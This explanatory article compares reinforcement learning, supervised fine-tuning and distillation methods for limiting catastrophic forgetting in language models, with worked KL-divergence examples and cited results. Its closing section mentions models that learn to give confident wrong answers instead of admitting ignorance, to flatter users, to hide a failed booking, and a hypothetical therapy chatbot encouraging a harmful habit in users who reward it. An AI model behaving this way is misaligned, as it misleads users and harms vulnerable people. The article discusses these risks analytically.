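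A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close. Suppose a base model gives three correct answers to a question with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.4 of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct answers that the model already writes, and it writes the first one four times as often as either of the others. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps these proportions, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. An SFT dataset may instead contain only the second answer, because its author happened to write that one, and a perfect imitator then gives it every time. Both models are always right, but their KL divergences from the base model differ greatly:

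reweighting the correct answers: log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats

imitating the second answer: log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The calculation averages over the new model's answers, as the KL penalty in RLHF does. Shenfeld and colleagues' law uses the opposite direction, averaging over the base model's answers. In that direction both results would be infinite, because the base model sometimes gives wrong answers that the new models never give. If, more realistically, both new models still answer wrongly 1% of the time and the imitator gives each of the other two correct answers 0.5% of the time, the divergences are 1.18 and 3.30 nats, so the order is the same. The choice of direction also made little difference in the toy task (96% against 93%).

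Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting model. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so the proof explains why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model but doesn't guarantee that it will. The team also can't yet explain why a large shift on the new task damages old abilities.

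### Negative examples or selective updates

Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that these wrong answers protect old knowledge. Shenfeld's team tested this on the chemistry questions with two further methods. One trained on only the correct answers from the model itself, and behaved much like GRPO. The other, SimPO, learned from a fixed set of right and wrong answers by other models, and behaved much like SFT. Using the model's own answers therefore mattered more than including wrong ones.

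In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation. When a model's answers to a question are all correct or all wrong, each reward equals the average, so GRPO doesn't change the model. SFT pushes the model towards the example answer every time, even if the model already knows the answer or the question is far too hard for it. On this explanation, GRPO forgets less because it makes fewer pointless changes.

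The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. Scores ended an average of 10.4 points below their best with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. In a smaller, text-only test, the model learned school mathematics and then questions from the US medical licensing exam. Its final mathematics score was 84.2% with GRPO and 71.3% with SFT.

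In the main experiment, SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, which may account for some of the forgetting. GRPO also learned less on some tasks. On questions about pathology images, the base model scored 21.8%, and its score rose to 41.3% with GRPO and 62.2% with SFT. A hospital that needed this skill might well accept some forgetting for the higher accuracy.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, dispute Lai and colleagues' explanation based on selective updates. When they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers to the same question, the models learned less but still forgot little in most cases. This rules out only part of the explanation, because with rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE also learns nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong. Skipping such questions may still help limit forgetting.

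### Replications and exceptions

Chen and colleagues' main experiment is a broader replication. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. The table shows the larger models' gains on the new task and their average losses on other tests, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
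|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

They also tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training. The models still forgot a great deal, even though this dataset is close to ideal in theory. It contains the correct answers in the base model's own proportions, as in the reweighting example. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned general knowledge this way, compared with 0.3 with GRPO.

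Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports a similar result for a larger model. Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after SFT on its own answers, at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines suggests that each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so training on it changes the model, and the remaining answers no longer match what the model would produce. Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. This takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step. The finding is consistent with Cursor's experience that data from an old version of a model becomes outdated.

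The link between KL divergence and forgetting has held up less well than the finding that reinforcement learning forgets less. The correlation was only 0.52 across Chen and colleagues' models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, although each calculation used only six models. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues found in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) that the model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. But they measured the divergence on old tasks instead of the new one, and they started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so this does not directly test the law.

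Theory also gives a reason to expect exceptions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a small KL divergence on the old tasks limits how much worse a model can get at them. A small divergence on the new task gives the same protection only if the new questions resemble the old ones. A model trained on medical questions could therefore change little on those questions and still lose some of its ability to draft contracts. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, models trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was very different from anything they could already do.

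SFT may have looked worse than it needs to. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how even perfectly correct examples can cause forgetting, because the language model also learns their style. Developers can limit forgetting by choosing gentler training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), SFT was highly competitive with self-distillation, a method designed to forget less, when researchers considered old abilities in choosing the settings. With either method, the final gains on the new task often caused the worst forgetting. Chen and colleagues, however, found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also kept SFT from reaching its best score on the new task.

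### A score for every token

A reward of 1 or 0 for a whole answer contains very little information, and it doesn't show where a long solution went wrong. On-policy distillation, which several developers use to merge expert models, gives more detailed feedback. The teacher model scores every token in the student's answer:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The student still learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. According to Thinking Machines, Qwen3's developers raised a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. The method needs a teacher that is already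 good at the task, and the student will also learn the teacher's mistakes.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines tested this while building an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. It first trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, either alone or mixed with ordinary chat prompts and the original model's answers to them. Training on the documents taught the model about the company but made it much worse at following instructions. Using LoRA did not prevent this decline, and the model learned less.

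Thinking Machines then ran on-policy distillation on ordinary chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This stage used no company documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

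Distillation restored most of the lost behaviour and also raised the knowledge score. A developer could alternate the two stages whenever new documents arrived. If the chat prompts included harmful requests, distillation from the original model might also restore lost refusals, but Thinking Machines did not test this.

The experiment also shows why reinforcement learning can't simply replace training on text. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model sometimes gives. If a model has a 0.1% chance of guessing a fact from a private document, 64 attempts have only a 6% chance of including at least one correct answer. In most specialist fields, some training on text or examples will still be necessary.

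The developers of large models use a great deal of reinforcement learning and still need to repair forgetting. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how GLM-5's developers used distillation from earlier versions of the model to counter forgetting between stages of reinforcement learning.

### A model that teaches itself

Many organisations have expert answers but neither a stronger teacher nor a program that can check new answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question and an expert's answer, while the student's contains only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, because training became unstable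 when the two sets of weights were identical.

This works if the model can use an example and still answer in its own way. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems without examples and all of them with a relevant example in its prompt. With the examples, it was 0.68 nats from its normal behaviour, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained on the same examples by SFT. The teacher, which is the model with the example in its prompt, therefore gave correct answers that were fairly close to what the student would have written.

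When one model learned chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with SFT it lost each skill once training on the next began. The model also learned new facts better with self-distillation. After training on questions about natural disasters from 2025, it got every detail right in 89% of its answers, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that needed the facts only indirectly, it scored 98% with self-distillation and 80% with SFT.

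The medical result shows how ordinary expert data can damage a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. OLMo 3 7B Think is such a model, but the medical examples contained no reasoning. SFT taught it to write less, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and left the reasoning almost as long as before. A language model graded the answers, so the exact figures are less certain than the gap of about 20 points between the two methods.

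Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT. It did worse than SFT in a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from an example in its prompt. It led by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 at 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", even though its own prompt included no such text. The comparison also somewhat favoured self-distillation, because the team chose the version of each model that did best on the new task, a practice that *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* warns can cause severe forgetting.

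A teacher's feedback loses much of its benefit when the teacher answers very differently from the student. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that, if the KL law holds, this mismatch adds to forgetting no matter how detailed the feedback is.

### When the reward is an opinion

The main comparisons used rewards based on checkable answers, and the results may not hold for users' ratings. With a right-or-wrong reward, all correct answers earn the same, so training can stop near the base model, but a reward model gives almost every answer a different score. If raters slightly preferred the second answer in the example above, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would keep making that answer more likely and could end 2.30 nats from the base model, exactly where imitation ended. Even with a KL penalty, InstructGPT lost some of its earlier abilities during reinforcement learning.

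Preferences can also change after a model has learned them. *CPPO* (2024) adapted proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to this problem by weighting each sample to control whether it mainly teaches the new preference or helps preserve earlier behaviour. This reduces forgetting of old preferences but doesn't test whether the old or new ones are sound.

The six tests in *RL's Razor* did not measure refusals of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests but averaged the results with scores for other abilities. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) measured safety directly and found that harmful answers hardly increased after reinforcement learning on checkable problems but increased substantially after SFT. This is encouraging for refusals of harmful requests, but models may still become less willing to admit ignorance. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement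 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites work in which models stopped declining questions they couldn't answer and gave confident wrong answers instead. A reward that gives nothing for "I don't know" encourages this, because a guess is sometimes right.

A reward can be wrong even if training on it causes little forgetting. A model can keep all its knowledge while it learns to flatter people or hide a failed booking. The KL divergence may also fail to show the problem, because it is an average. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns to encourage a harmful habit in the 2% of users who reward it for doing so, and the probability of such an answer rises from 5% to 100% for them. The KL divergence is 3 nats for those users but only 0.06 nats averaged over all users, far less than the 0.51 nats in the example where the model merely stopped giving wrong answers.
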